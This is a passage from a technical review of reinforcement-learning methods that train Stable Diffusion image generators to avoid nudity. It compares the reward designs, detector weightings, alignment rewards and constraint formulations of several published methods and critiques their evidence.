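The adapter made the average reward rise faster, but its effect is hard to predict. With 4, 8, 16 and 32 adapted tokens, the nudity removal rate after 60 epochs was 98.0%, 83.7%, 96.8% and 83.4%, respectively. Han and Li suggest that more tokens need longer training, but that wouldn't explain why 16 did so much better than 8. If each figure comes from a single run, much of the variation could be chance. The final results can't be credited to the safety reward alone, because the generator it trained also had the adapter.

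The adapter also makes the change easier to undo. A publisher can merge a LoRA into the original weights, but can't merge this adapter because it treats four positions differently from the rest. It has to remain a separate component, which someone running the model on their own machine could leave out. The design carries over to SDXL, a larger Stable Diffusion model, but not directly to FLUX, where text and image tokens share the same attention layers.

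### Comparing pictures from the same prompt

ForceForget's four prompts all ask for roughly the same thing. A more varied set causes a problem because some prompts lead to low rewards whatever the generator does. In SafeDiffusion-R1, harmless prompts typically earn rewards of 0.25 to 0.30, while explicit pictures made from unsafe prompts earn less than 0.08. For example, two pictures from an unsafe prompt might earn 0.04 and 0.08, and two from a harmless prompt 0.25 and 0.30. The average of all four is about 0.17. Both pictures from the unsafe prompt look bad compared with that average, and both from the harmless prompt look good, although the difference comes mostly from the prompts.

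GRPO (group relative policy optimization) compares each picture only with others from the same prompt, so the 0.08 picture gets a positive advantage and the 0.25 picture a negative one. According to *Advantage Weighted Matching* (2025), the method comes from DeepSeekMath, a project on mathematical reasoning in language models, which replaced the second network that PPO uses to predict rewards with the group's mean reward. Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO later combined GRPO with DDPO's treatment of denoising.

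Kumar and colleagues generate 16 pictures for each prompt in their main experiments. All 16 start from the same noise, so they differ only because of the randomness added during generation. Training goes through each batch three times and uses 40 of the 50 steps, skipping the earliest and noisiest. The prompts include about 1,900 that ask for nudity and more than 7,100 harmless ones about details such as the number, colour and position of objects. A full run of 300 epochs takes about 72 GPU-hours, six times ForceForget's total, though on different hardware.

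GRPO works with a black-box detector, but the detector has to give different scores to pictures from the same prompt. If it outputs only yes or no and flags all 16 pictures, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to training. This is likely early in training, when nearly every picture from an explicit prompt is explicit. A graded score avoids the problem, but when the 16 pictures are equally explicit, their ranking depends on whatever else affects the score.

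### Finding the steps that mattered

DDPO and GRPO give every step of a picture the same advantage. If a figure's clothing took shape around step 20, the 30 steps after it get as much credit as the steps that produced it. CGRU's critic addresses this by estimating the final reward at every step:

$$V_\phi(x_t, c, t) \approx \mathbb{E}[\,r(x_0, c) \mid x_t, c, t\,].$$

The advantage at each step is the final reward minus the critic's estimate of it at that step. Suppose a picture ends with a reward of 0.9. If the critic's estimate was 0.3 near the start and 0.85 with ten steps to go, the advantage is 0.6 at the earlier step and 0.05 at the later one.

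This correctly gives little credit to steps taken after the outcome was clear, but it is less precise about earlier steps. If the estimate stayed at 0.3 until step 20 and then jumped to 0.9, steps 1 to 19 would get the same credit as step 20, 0.6. Only averaging over many pictures can separate step 20's effect from theirs.

To build the critic, Vysotskyi and colleagues decode each noisy intermediate image into pixels and pass it to an image classifier that also receives the step number. They train it to reduce the squared difference between its estimate and the finished image's reward. They start training the critic before changing the generator, then keep training it alongside the generator so that its estimates don't become outdated. In a test with 20 kinds of object, the critic identified the right one from intermediate images 43% of the time, against 30% for a version without the step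 number. The estimates are still rough, but by the baseline argument above, a poor critic makes the updates noisier without biasing them.

Vysotskyi and colleagues compared CGRU with DDPO on the beauty score and found that rewards rose faster and gradients varied less with CGRU. They didn't repeat the comparison for nudity, so the size of the benefit there is unknown. The detector still scores only finished pictures, but using a critic means training a second network and decoding many intermediate images. Runs took 2 to 5 hours on one H100, a much faster card than ForceForget's, and used about 35 GB of its memory.

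### Training a controller instead

Han and Lee leave the generator frozen, so they don't have to work out how to update its millions of weights. Instead, they train a controller, a network with about 0.8 million weights whose only output is the steering strength, $a_t$, between 0 and 1. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the controller acts every five steps, nine times per picture.

At each of those steps the frozen generator predicts the noise three times: with no prompt, with the user's prompt, and with a prompt that describes unsafe content. Subtracting the no-prompt prediction from the other two shows which way each prompt pushes every number in the compressed image. Where the two prompts push in the same direction, and the unsafe push is at least 0.05, the program takes the smaller of the two. It leaves all other numbers alone. The result is a correction $d_t$, and the new noise prediction is

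$$\tilde\epsilon_t = \epsilon_t^{\text{base}} - 3\,a_t\,d_t.$$

If the user's prompt pushes a number by 0.20 and the unsafe prompt pushes it by 0.30, the correction at full strength is 3 × 0.20 = 0.60. The generator normally multiplies the user's prompt's push by 7.5, to 1.50, so even at full strength the correction removes at most 40% of that. If the two pushes have opposite signs, the correction is zero. The correction is meant to remove the unsafe part of a prompt and keep the rest.

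The controller's input is a short summary of the current image and noise prediction, the step number, and an unsafe score from the probe, the small network that imitates NudeNet and OpenAI's moderation service. It also has a memory of earlier steps, so it can respond to a sudden rise in the score. Its reward at each intervention is

$$r_t = \lambda_s(t)\,F_t - 0.1\,C_t - 0.05\,D_t.$$

Here $F_t$ is how far the unsafe score has fallen over the five steps. $C_t$ grows with the strength of the intervention, and $D_t$ grows as the compressed image moves away from where the generator would have taken it. After the last step, the controller also gets a reward for the finished picture, based on its beauty, its match to the prompt and the two real detectors' unsafe score.

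The weight $\lambda_s(t)$ rises from 0.1 to 1.0 during denoising, because early estimates of the final picture are less reliable. A drop of 0.3 in the unsafe score therefore adds about 0.03 to the reward near the start and 0.3 near the end. As a side effect, the formula can reward a late correction more than an early one, although late corrections have fewer steps in which to take effect. The intermediate reward seems to help. When Han and Lee removed it, the share of unsafe pictures on ordinary test prompts rose from 19% to 31%, as measured by the detectors used in training.

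This method places the greatest demands on the detector because it needs usable scores for unfinished pictures. Han and Lee collected 5,000 denoising runs to train the probe that provides these scores. They then trained the controller for 20,000 runs on a single graphics card, and each generator needs its own controller. The extra predictions also slow generation after training. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, a picture takes 2.05 seconds with interventions every five steps and 4.35 seconds with interventions at every step.

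### Using the detector's internals

All the methods so far learn from the score alone. DRaFT, from Clark and colleagues, also uses the detector's weights to calculate how each pixel affects the score, then traces that effect back through the image decoder and the denoising steps. DRaFT can therefore calculate which way to change every pixel from a single picture, while DDPO has to infer what made a picture safer from many random variations. On the beauty score, DRaFT trained more than 200 times faster than DDPO.

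Following the effect back through all 50 steps takes a lot of memory. Clark and colleagues reduce this by storing only the input to each step and recomputing the rest when needed. They found that going back through every step makes the gradients explode, or grow too large to be useful. Going back through only the last step gave the best results for the amount of computation used. The whole picture can still change, because the same LoRA weights act at every step. Another version adds fresh noise to the finished picture twice and repeats the last step, which roughly doubles efficiency for about 10% more computation.

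DRaFT can't use detectors that developers can only query, like OpenAI's moderation service. The score also has to vary smoothly, so a count of exposed body parts wouldn't work. The confidence scores behind the count might work, because Clark and colleagues did something similar with an open object detector. They prompted the generator with "a farmer market" and penalised the detector's scores for people, along with the area of the boxes around them. Most of the pictures had people in the background before training, but contained only vegetables afterwards.

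The gradients that make DRaFT fast can also lead training to pictures that exploit the detector's mistakes. Clark and colleagues demonstrated this deliberately by training the generator to draw animals that a classifier would label as cats, using prompts like "mouse". The animals mostly kept their shapes but acquired cat-like textures. A nudity detector that relies on skin texture could be exploited in a similar way, so DRaFT needs a more robust detector than a method that learns from scores alone does.

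### Indirect routes

A detector can also influence training without supplying a reward for each update, most simply by selecting the training data. Clark and colleagues describe earlier work in which researchers generated pictures with the original model, discarded those with low rewards or gave them less weight, and fine-tuned the model on the result. With a nudity detector, the generator would train on pictures the detector had passed, using the ordinary noise-prediction error. This needs no step probabilities or access to the detector's internals. But all the pictures come from the original generator, so the detector never scores the new generator's mistakes. Repeating the process with pictures from the updated generator fixes that, and Clark and colleagues regard the repeated version as a simple kind of reinforcement learning.

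Another approach trains the generator on pairs of pictures, making the preferred one more probable relative to the other. Vysotskyi and colleagues cite DUO (Direct Unlearning Optimization), which uses pairs of unsafe and safe examples. A detector could choose the preferred picture in each pair, but training would then ignore how much the scores differ. A pair with unsafe scores of 0.95 and 0.05 would count the same as one with 0.52 and 0.48, where the detector may have ranked the pictures wrongly. Kumar and colleagues object that preference data is usually fixed in advance, so it can't cover unsafe content that emerges as the generator changes.

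Reinforcement learning can also train a model that rewrites prompts, as in work from 2022 that Clark and colleagues cite. If the reward came from a nudity detector, the rewriter would learn which wordings lead to safer pictures. Anyone running the generator on their own machine could skip the rewriter, just as they could skip an output filter.

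## The weights on safe and unsafe scores

A detector can return several scores for one picture, but the training update needs a single number. In ForceForget, Han and Li get that number by multiplying two of the classifier's scores by fixed weights and adding the results:

$$r = \alpha s + \beta u.$$

Here $s$ is the "neutral" score, $u$ is the "porn" score, $\alpha$ is the positive weight on $s$, and $\beta$ is the negative weight on $u$. With the paper's setting of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = -2$, an increase in the porn score lowers a picture's reward twice as much as an equal increase in the neutral score raises it.

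The training program rescales the reward before using it, which removes most of the weights' effect. Making $\beta$ more negative therefore does little to make training penalize nudity more heavily.

### Why the weights cancel with two classes

CGRU has no such weights, because its reward is simply $1 - p$, where $p$ is the detector's NSFW probability. Vysotskyi and colleagues might seem to have given up the chance to punish unsafe pictures more than they reward safe ones, but with only two classes there is nothing to give up. The two scores add up to 1, so $u = 1 - s$, and the weighted formula becomes

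$$r = \alpha s + \beta(1 - s) = \beta + (\alpha - \beta)\,s.$$

The lowest possible reward is $\beta$, when $s = 0$, and the highest is $\alpha$, when $s = 1$. To make the reward run from 0 to 1, a program subtracts $\beta$ and divides by $\alpha - \beta$:

$$\frac{r - \beta}{\alpha - \beta} = s.$$

Both weights have disappeared, so the generator would train on the same numbers whether a developer chose (1, −1), (1, −2) or (1, −100) for $(\alpha, \beta)$.

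Standardising the rewards has the same effect. Subtracting the mean removes $\beta$, and dividing by the standard deviation removes $\alpha - \beta$. Kumar and colleagues consider this an advantage, because the scale of a reward then can't destabilise training.

The cancellation can fail if the program adds an alignment reward before it standardises. The safety reward spans 2 units at (1, −1) and 3 units at (1, −2), so safety would make up a larger share of the total in the second setting. ForceForget avoids this by scaling both rewards to the same range before adding them. Scale can also matter in CGRU, which subtracts the critic's estimate from the reward but, as described, doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Multiplying the reward by ten would therefore multiply the advantages by ten, although a cap on the gradient limits the effect on each update.

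### Pictures that are neither neutral nor porn

ForceForget's classifier probably has more than two classes, and its reward leaves out the rest. Let $o$ be the total score of all the other classes, so that $s + u + o = 1$. The same rescaling now gives

$$\frac{r - \beta}{\alpha - \beta} = s + k\,o, \qquad k = \frac{-\beta}{\alpha - \beta}.$$

A picture that is entirely neutral still scores 1, and one that is entirely porn still scores 0. The two weights control only $k$, the score of a picture that falls entirely into other classes. $k$ is 0.50 at (1, −1), 0.67 at (1, −2) and 0.33 at (2, −1), and doubling both weights doesn't change it.

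This calculation isn't in the paper by Han and Li. They write only that they scale the safety and alignment rewards to the range from 0 to 1, without giving the method, so the formula assumes the most direct one. Here is what it does to three invented pictures:

| Picture | Neutral | Porn | Other | Reward at (1, −1) | Reward at (1, −2) | Reward at (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
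| B | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.38 |

The weights barely affect A, a plainly harmless picture, or B, a plainly explicit one. They mainly change the reward for C.

Surprisingly, a heavier penalty on porn raises the rescaled reward for everything that is neither porn nor neutral. Before rescaling, moving $\beta$ from −1 to −2 lowers C's reward from 0 to −0.15. But it lowers B's reward much further, from −0.70 to −1.50, so C ends up closer to the top of the range after rescaling.

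The weights can determine whether training makes a picture more or less probable. If A, B and C made up a whole batch, C's advantage would be −0.09 at (1, −1), +0.12 at (1, −2) and −0.30 at (2, −1). Only (1, −2), the setting ForceForget uses, would make C more probable.

Whether this leniency is good depends on what C shows. If C is a bikini photo, with most of its score under "sexy", it may help, because the generator gets substantial credit for putting some clothes on a naked person, even if the result isn't yet neutral. But if C is an explicit cartoon, with most of its score under "hentai", the generator gets the same credit for turning a pornographic photo into a pornographic drawing.

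The two weights can't separate these cases because the formula gives every other class a weight of zero, but a separate weight for each class could. The explicit cartoon in the earlier example, with 0.90 for hentai, got −0.07 from ForceForget's formula, and adding a weight of −2 for hentai would lower that to −1.87. Rescaling always removes two degrees of freedom, so a five-class classifier leaves a developer three independent choices, of which ForceForget uses one.

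Other ways of scaling to the same range could change the result. If the program sets the best picture in each batch to 1 and the worst to 0, the weights still cancel in the two-class case, and C scores 0.44, 0.57 and 0.32 at the three settings. But if the program replaces every negative reward with 0, the weights don't cancel. At (1, −2), B and C would both score 0, so the safety reward would no longer favour the in-between picture over the explicit one.

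### The test of three settings

Han and Li trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 for 60 epochs at each of these three settings, changing nothing else. They measured the nudity removal rate (NRR) on I2P's sexual prompts and the CLIP score on 3,000 harmless COCO captions. The table adds $k$ and the number of unsafe pictures that each NRR implies, assuming one picture for each of the 931 sexual prompts.

| α, β | k | NRR (%) | Unsafe pictures out of 931 | CLIP score |
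|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, −1 | 0.33 | 90.98 | 84 | 30.864 |
| 1, −1 | 0.50 | 82.92 | 159 | 30.985 |
| 1, −2 | 0.67 | 97.96 | 19 | 30.786 |

They conclude that a larger negative weight helps the generator erase NSFW content more efficiently. The comparison between (1, −1) and (1, −2) supports this, and the difference is larger than it looks from the percentages. Stable Diffusion 1.5 reaches 78.3% without safety training, which corresponds to about 202 unsafe pictures. Compared with this baseline, (1, −1) removed only about a fifth of the unsafe pictures and (1, −2) about nine tenths. The baseline is approximate because the trained generators started from version 1.4.

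The result at (2, −1) doesn't fit the conclusion. That setting has the same negative weight as (1, −1) but produced about half as many unsafe pictures. The relative size of the negative weight doesn't explain the results either, because it is smallest at (2, −1), which came second. If the program rescales directly, the settings differ only in $k$, and NRR falls and then rises as $k$ increases. A middle value could really be the worst, but with three runs, chance explains the pattern at least as well.

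Han and Li report no repeated runs, so nobody can tell how much of the 15-point gap between the best and worst settings comes from the weights. Another run with the same settings would start from different random numbers and train on different pictures, so it could produce a different rate. The number of test pictures is a smaller problem. With 931 of them, a rate of 83% has a margin of error of about 2.4 points, much less than the gaps in the table, but that margin describes only one trained generator.

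Another of their experiments is a reason to be cautious about these results. They trained one generator with no safety reward, using only the alignment reward, which also favours clothed people. It reached an NRR of 93.89% after 50 epochs, higher than two of the three settings in the table. Adding a penalty for porn is unlikely to make a generator worse at avoiding nudity, so it is more likely that some of these runs learned slowly or did worse by chance.

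The CLIP scores suggest something similar. The more nudity a run removed, the lower its score on harmless captions, although the scores span only 0.2 points. Han and Li varied the reward weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, which balance safety against alignment, in two more runs, and these roughly follow the same trend. So the runs may differ mainly in how far each generator had moved from the original after 60 epochs. Measuring each run once, at the end, can't show whether a setting removes more nudity in the long run or just removes it sooner.

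Repeating each setting with several random seeds would help. Vysotskyi and colleagues combined results from three seeds in their CGRU experiments. For ForceForget, three seeds at each of three settings would take about 108 GPU-hours, and Han and Li say they tested so few settings because their computing resources were limited. A single extra run at (2, −2) would also help. If the rescaling is linear, that setting is equivalent to (1, −1), so any difference between the two results would be due to chance.

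The weights (1, −2) are still the sensible starting point for using ForceForget, because they gave the best result. But these three runs don't establish that the larger penalty caused that result.

### Weighting body parts

Weights have more influence on scores that don't have to add up to 1, such as NudeNet's confidences for body parts. In ShieldDiff, Han and colleagues multiply the score for each NudeNet class by a factor that depends on how much nudity that class reveals. They don't publish the factors or the exact formula, but a simple version would be

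$$r = -\sum_j f_j\, d_j,$$

where $d_j$ is NudeNet's confidence that it has found exposed part $j$, and $f_j$ is the factor for that part. Multiplying all the factors by the same number makes no difference after standardising, but the ratios between them do matter.

Suppose the factor is 1.0 for genitals and 0.5 for buttocks. A picture in which NudeNet detects genitals with a confidence of 0.60 gets a reward of −0.60, and one in which it detects buttocks with a confidence of 0.95 gets −0.475. With equal factors, the second picture would get the lower reward because NudeNet's confidence was higher. The factors therefore let a developer make the reward reflect severity as well as confidence.

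The result also depends on how the program combines several detections. If it adds them up, three people with bare buttocks, each detected at 0.95, get −1.425, a heavier penalty than the one for exposed genitals. If it counts only the worst detection, the group gets −0.475. In their tests, Han and colleagues use one measure that adds up the detection scores and another that takes the highest, but they don't specify which approach the training reward uses.

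ShieldDiff also doesn't compare its unequal factors with equal ones. The method removes most nudity in the paper's tests, but those results can't show whether the unequal factors contributed.

### Weighting two detectors

The weight in the blend that Han and Lee use can't cancel either, because it combines the scores of two separate detectors. They give NudeNet a weight of 0.4 and OpenAI's moderation service a weight of 0.6, so the unsafe score is

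$$0.4\,n + 0.6\,m.$$

NudeNet alone can't push a picture over the threshold of 0.5, because its highest possible score adds only 0.4. A picture with that score also needs a moderation score above 0.17 to count as unsafe. A score above 0.83 from the moderation service is enough by itself.

The weight also affects which of two pictures training would favor. Suppose a nude picture has $n = 0.9$ and $m = 0.5$, and a gory one has $n = 0$ and $m = 0.9$. With Han and Lee's weights, the nude picture has the higher unsafe score, 0.66 against 0.54. With a NudeNet weight of 0.2, the gory picture would have the higher score, 0.72 against 0.58. Choosing the weight therefore means deciding how bad nudity is compared with violence. Han and Lee don't report testing other values.

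The moderation endpoint has the larger weight in the unsafe score, but they list it as "text-moderation-latest", a name that suggests a model for text, and don't explain how it scores a picture. If it scored a description of the picture, for example, 60% of the unsafe score would depend on what the description mentioned.

### What a heavier penalty can do

A developer who wants stricter training could also add a large penalty for unsafe pictures. Kumar and colleagues tried this in an experiment separate from their main method. They started with a CLIP-based reward that is higher when a picture matches a harmless prompt and lower when it matches an unsafe one. They then added a fixed penalty, such as −5, whenever LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, classified a picture as matching an unsafe description. The average unsafe score from NudeNet fell from 0.246 to 0.151. Image quality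 got slightly worse as measured by FID, which rose from 99.59 to 103.40.

A penalty of 5 is much larger than ordinary rewards of about 0.3, but standardising limits its effect. If LLaVA flags one picture in a group of 16, that picture's advantage is about −3.9, whether the penalty is 5 or 50. The other 15 pictures each get about +0.26, because the differences between them are tiny compared with the penalty. Training then barely distinguishes a good safe picture from a poor one. If LLaVA flags all 16, the penalty cancels out and only the original reward separates them.

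Kumar and colleagues also tested a penalty-only reward. They used only unsafe prompts and multiplied the CLIP score by −1, so images that matched the prompt less received a higher reward. This is similar to setting $\alpha$ to zero. The average unsafe score fell from 0.99 to 0.018, but FID rose from 90.91 to 167.49 and the CLIP score fell from 27.07 to 23.31. Their steering reward lowered the unsafe score further, to 0.002, with an FID of 98.52.

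A reward like this penalizes what the generator should avoid without indicating what it should draw instead, which may explain the damage. But the steering run also trained on about 7,000 harmless prompts, while the penalty-only run had none, so some of the damage may come from the lack of harmless prompts.

### One strength for every prompt

Han and Li acknowledge that ForceForget treats all unsafe prompts with the same strength, because its weights are fixed. It may therefore erase too much when a prompt is only mildly unsafe and penalise too little when it is highly unsafe.

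Varying the weights by prompt would not be enough to fix this, because ForceForget's four training prompts are all about equally explicit. Training includes no mildly suggestive prompts for a weight to apply to, so the generator's response to such prompts is a side effect of what it learned from those four. Adaptive weights would need training prompts that range from mild to severe, like the captions used for CGRU.

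If the program standardises rewards separately for each prompt, it would also have to multiply the advantages after standardising to make severe prompts count for more. Doubling the rewards for a severe prompt before standardising doubles both their differences from the mean and their standard deviation, so the advantages stay the same.

SafeDiffusion-R1 adapts to prompts in a simple way, shifting a prompt's encoding only when the prompt looks unsafe. But the strength of the shift is fixed at 0.5, so a slightly unsafe prompt gets the same strength as an extreme one. Kumar and colleagues found that strengths of 0.8 to 1.0 brought diminishing returns and a slight risk of over-correction.

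Han and Lee's controller adjusts how strongly it steers each picture several times during generation. A fixed strength of 0.5 gave a worse FID, 17.21 against 15.76, and the highest unsafe score in a batch of 25 pictures averaged 0.76, against 0.68 with the controller. This is modest evidence that adapting the strength helps, because they tried just one fixed strength and the unsafe scores varied between batches by more than the difference between the two averages. The controller also adapts only its steering strength, and the weights in its training reward don't depend on the prompt.

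### Setting a limit instead of a weight

Fixed weights also cause trouble outside reinforcement learning. Many erasure methods minimise an erasing error plus a weight times a preservation error, which measures damage to other content. According to *HOSE* (2026), too small a weight harms image quality, and too large a weight leaves the erasure incomplete. HOSE instead treats preservation as a constraint, requiring the edit to leave the generator's handling of general concepts unchanged.

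The same idea could work with a safety reward. The developer would set a limit on the average porn score, $d$, and let the program find the weight needed to meet it. After each batch, the program would update the penalty weight, $\mu$, by

$$\mu \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \mu + \eta\,(\bar u - d)\big),$$

where $\bar u$ is the average porn score in the batch and $\eta$ sets the speed of the change. The reward would be the alignment reward minus $\mu u$. While pictures exceed the limit, the penalty grows, and once they are safely below it, the penalty shrinks. Mathematicians call $\mu$ a Lagrange multiplier. According to *ReCAST* (2026), SafeRLHF, a method for language models, uses one to balance helpfulness against harmlessness in place of a fixed weight.

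If the limit is 0.05 and $\eta$ is 1, a batch with an average porn score of 0.65 raises $\mu$ by 0.60. Later, when the average is down to 0.01, each batch lowers $\mu$ by only 0.04. The penalty can therefore stay too high for a long time and keep changing pictures that are already safe.

*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) analyses this problem. The usual update bases the penalty on the sum of past violations, so the penalty lags behind the current state of training, and both can swing back and forth. The paper proposes adding two terms to the penalty, one for the size of the current violation and one for how fast it is changing. The penalty can then start to fall as soon as the violations do.

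Researchers already use constraints to erase concepts from image generators, but they constrain different things. *EraseAnything++* (2026) erases as much as possible while keeping the damage to other concepts within a set tolerance, which suits a developer who can't accept much loss of quality. *Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (2026) keeps the generator as close as possible to the original while requiring a minimum distance from the unwanted concept, so it suits a developer who has a firm safety requirement. Both methods measure erasure through the generator's own probabilities, not through a nudity detector, so their results don't show how well a constraint would work with a safety reward.

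A single limit on the average still wouldn't solve the problem of mild and severe prompts, because the generator could meet it by making nearly every picture safe and leaving a few fully explicit. A separate limit for each prompt would prevent that, but each limit needs its own multiplier. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, study the general version of this problem, in which every situation the system can be in has its own multiplier. They use a neural network to predict the multipliers. They report that the standard way of training this network causes severe oscillations, and that adding a penalty that grows with the square of the violation made training more stable. For an image generator, the network would take a prompt and return its penalty weight.

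The multiplier can also change during denoising, as in *Constrained Diffusion Models with Primal-Dual Inference* (2026), which trains one network to work with a range of multipliers. The method could adapt them to each picture, but a user might be able to set them to zero.

All of these methods would still depend on the detector if the limit is based on its scores. If the detector gives ordinary pictures of clothed people an average porn score of 0.03 and the developer sets a limit of 0.02, the generator can't meet the limit by dressing people. The penalty would keep rising until the generator produced lower-scoring pictures, perhaps by leaving people out. A developer would first need to measure the detector's average score on harmless pictures and set the limit above it.

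## The second reward that keeps images faithful to the prompt

A nudity detector scores only the image, so a harmless picture can earn a high safety reward even if it has nothing to do with the prompt. Suppose the prompt is "a nude woman on a beach" and the generator makes three pictures: a nude woman on a beach, a woman in a dress on a beach, and a teapot. Their safety rewards might be 0.05, 0.90 and 0.97. The teapot scores highest because it shows no skin, so training makes teapots slightly more likely.

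A generator could maximise this reward by returning the image that the detector scores as safest, whatever the prompt. Training is unlikely to get that far, because it starts from a working generator and changes it in small steps, but the reward doesn't prevent gradual drift in that direction. Vysotskyi and colleagues write that a reward should penalise unwanted content and preserve both image quality and the match to the prompt. Their reward for nudity contains only the detector's score, so CGRU depends on small updates and short training to preserve everything else.

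The other systems also reward a match between the picture and a text. They differ in which text they use.

### Matching the user's own prompt

Han and colleagues report that without the CLIP score in ShieldDiff's reward, the generator lost some image quality and followed prompts less closely. They give example images but no measurements, so the size of the effect is unknown.

It is simplest to compare each picture with the user's prompt, but if the prompt asks for nudity, a nude picture matches it best. In the beach example, the CLIP matches might be 0.30 for the nude woman, 0.26 for the woman in a dress and 0.05 for the teapot. Adding the safety rewards gives totals of 0.35, 1.16 and 1.02, so the woman in a dress has the highest total. She would still have it if the program multiplied the matches by any weight between about 0.33 and 21. Below that range the teapot would score highest, and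 above it the nude picture would.

That range is wide only if the detector recognises the nudity. If the nude picture is a painting and the detector gives it a safety reward of 0.85, it gets the higher combined reward at any weight above 1.25. The alignment reward then pushes the generator towards the nudity that the detector missed.

*Iterative Prompt Refinement for Safer Text-to-Image Generation* (Jeon, Oh et al., 2025) uses the same kind of reward to train a model that rewrites prompts, leaving the generator unchanged. The reward adds one minus the Q16 score to a weighted CLIP score for how well the picture matches the user's original prompt. The rewriter looks at each picture and either changes the prompt or keeps it, and a bonus for keeping it discourages changes to prompts that already work. Allowing three rewrites instead of one cut the share of inappropriate pictures from 18% to 13%,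 but the match to the original prompt fell from 0.233 to 0.212, so the second reward didn't remove the trade-off between safety and faithfulness. A larger rewriter matched the original prompt better (0.239 after three rewrites) but left 16% of the pictures inappropriate.

Han and Lee also compare the picture with the original prompt. Their controller's reward for a finished picture is

$$r_{\text{final}} = A - U + 0.5\,P,$$

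where $A$ is a beauty score, $U$ is the blended unsafe score from the two detectors, and $P$ is the CLIP match. If they use the raw scores, the prompt has little influence. The beauty score runs from about 1 to 10, while a change in $P$ from 0.27 to 0.31 adds only 0.02 to the reward.

Han and Lee tested the controller without this final reward, leaving only the rewards it gets during denoising. FID rose from 15.76 to 18.43, compared with 14.43 for the unmodified generator, and the CLIP score fell from 0.31 to 0.27. The penalties for strong interventions and for moving away from the original picture were still in place, so they weren't enough to preserve quality. When Han and Lee instead removed the rewards during denoising and kept the final one, FID was almost unchanged at 15.92.

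This is good evidence that the final reward helps image quality, but it doesn't separate the effect of the beauty score from that of the prompt match. Removing the final reward also removes $U$, the penalty for an unsafe result. Without the final reward, the share of unsafe pictures rose from 19% to 22%, a difference that may not mean much. In Han and Lee's main comparison, 21% of the full system's pictures were unsafe on the same type of prompts.

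### Matching a cleaned caption

Han and Li avoid rewarding a match to an unsafe prompt by writing a new text for every picture. They use BLIP, a model that describes images, and delete words such as "nude", "sex" and "breast" from its caption. CLIP then compares the picture with the cleaned caption and with a fixed target sentence, "a photo of person wearing cloth". The alignment reward is the sum of the two matches:

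$$r_{\text{align}} = \text{CLIP}(x_0, \text{cleaned caption}) + \text{CLIP}(x_0, \text{target}).$$

In the paper's example, the prompt is "naked" and the generator draws a nude woman. BLIP captions the picture "a nude woman with blond hair", and the filter shortens this to "a woman with blond hair". CLIP might give the picture a match score of 0.26 with the shortened caption and 0.19 with the target sentence.

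The classifier scores the same picture separately. If it gives 0.05 for neutral and 0.90 for porn, the safety reward is −1.75, or 0.08 after rescaling to the range from 0 to 1. Han and Li also rescale the alignment reward to that range. If they do so by halving the sum of the matches, the alignment reward is 0.225 and the total reward is 0.31. The table compares this picture with two others, and all the scores are invented.

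| Picture | Safety reward | Match to cleaned caption | Match to target | Alignment reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nude woman | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.225 | 0.31 |
| Woman in a dress | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.275 | 1.23 |
| Teapot | 0.98 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.215 | 1.20 |

The match to the cleaned caption doesn't penalise the teapot, because BLIP would describe it as a teapot and a clear picture of a teapot matches that description very well. Since the caption comes from the picture, this part of the reward favours pictures that are easy to describe, whatever the user asked for. It also discourages nudity a little, because the cleaned caption leaves out something that a nude picture shows. But that effect is lost if BLIP describes a nude picture as "a woman lying on a bed", because the filter has nothing to delete.

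Only the reward for matching the target sentence scores the woman in a dress above the teapot. Han and Li added it to stop the generator from drifting towards arbitrary content late in training. They found that including it improved erasure, even though the average match to the target changed little during training. Both can be true because CLIP match scores cover a narrow range, so a small difference can still determine which picture in a batch scores higher.

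ForceForget's alignment reward doesn't measure whether the generator follows the user's prompt. The four training prompts are one word each and contain little to follow besides the request for nudity. The training includes no harmless prompts, so the generator keeps its ability to follow them only to the extent that training doesn't damage it.

### Training with one reward at a time

To show that the alignment reward was necessary, Han and Li trained one generator with only the safety reward and another with only the alignment reward. Every ten epochs, they measured NRR on I2P's 931 sexual prompts and the CLIP score on 1,000 harmless COCO captions.

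| Epoch | Safety only: NRR (%) | Safety only: CLIP | Alignment only: NRR (%) | Alignment only: CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.76 | 31.05 | 91.94 | 31.15 |
| 20 | 90.12 | 30.64 | 92.48 | 31.05 |
| 30 | 95.70 | 30.26 | 93.56 | 31.02 |
| 40 | 96.24 | 21.16 | 93.45 | 30.94 |
| 50 | 96.13 | 29.84 | 93.89 | 31.01 |

The 21.16 at epoch 40 is probably a misprint or a failed measurement. A real drop of nine points would mean the generator had nearly stopped following captions and then recovered within ten epochs, with almost no change in NRR. A value of about 30 would fit the other results.

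Without that value, the safety-only generator still lost 1.2 points of CLIP score between epochs 10 and 50, while the alignment-only generator lost 0.14. A steady decline is expected when the reward doesn't depend on what the picture shows. The decline was modest, and the generator was far from drawing the same object for every prompt. Longer training could have lowered the score further, since it was still falling when the run ended.

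If Han and Li generated one picture per prompt, the alignment reward alone had removed roughly 70% of the unsafe pictures by epoch 50, without using the nudity detector. Stable Diffusion 1.5 would produce about 202 unsafe pictures without safety training, compared with about 57 from the alignment-only generator and about 36 from the safety-only generator. At epochs 10 and 20, the alignment-only generator produced fewer unsafe pictures than the safety-only one. Han and Li's conclusion that the generator "struggles to erase the nudity concept" with the alignment reward alone is stronger than these results support.

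The likely reason is the target sentence, because a reward for pictures of people wearing clothes also acts as a safety reward. The keyword filter adds to the effect. Han and Li's experiments on other concepts also suggest that the alignment reward can erase a concept by itself. They dropped the safety reward when they trained generators to forget objects and artistic styles. After they trained a generator on the prompt "Church", a classifier recognised a church in none of its test pictures, down from 73.8%, and the generator drew something like a prayer rug instead.

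This makes it hard to tell how much the detector contributes to ForceForget. Using both rewards gave an NRR of 97.96%, better than either run in the table, but after 60 epochs instead of 50. A clearer test would be to change the target to "a photo of a person", turn off the keyword filter, and train with and without the detector. If most of the nudity disappeared only when the detector was on, the removal could be attributed to its scores.

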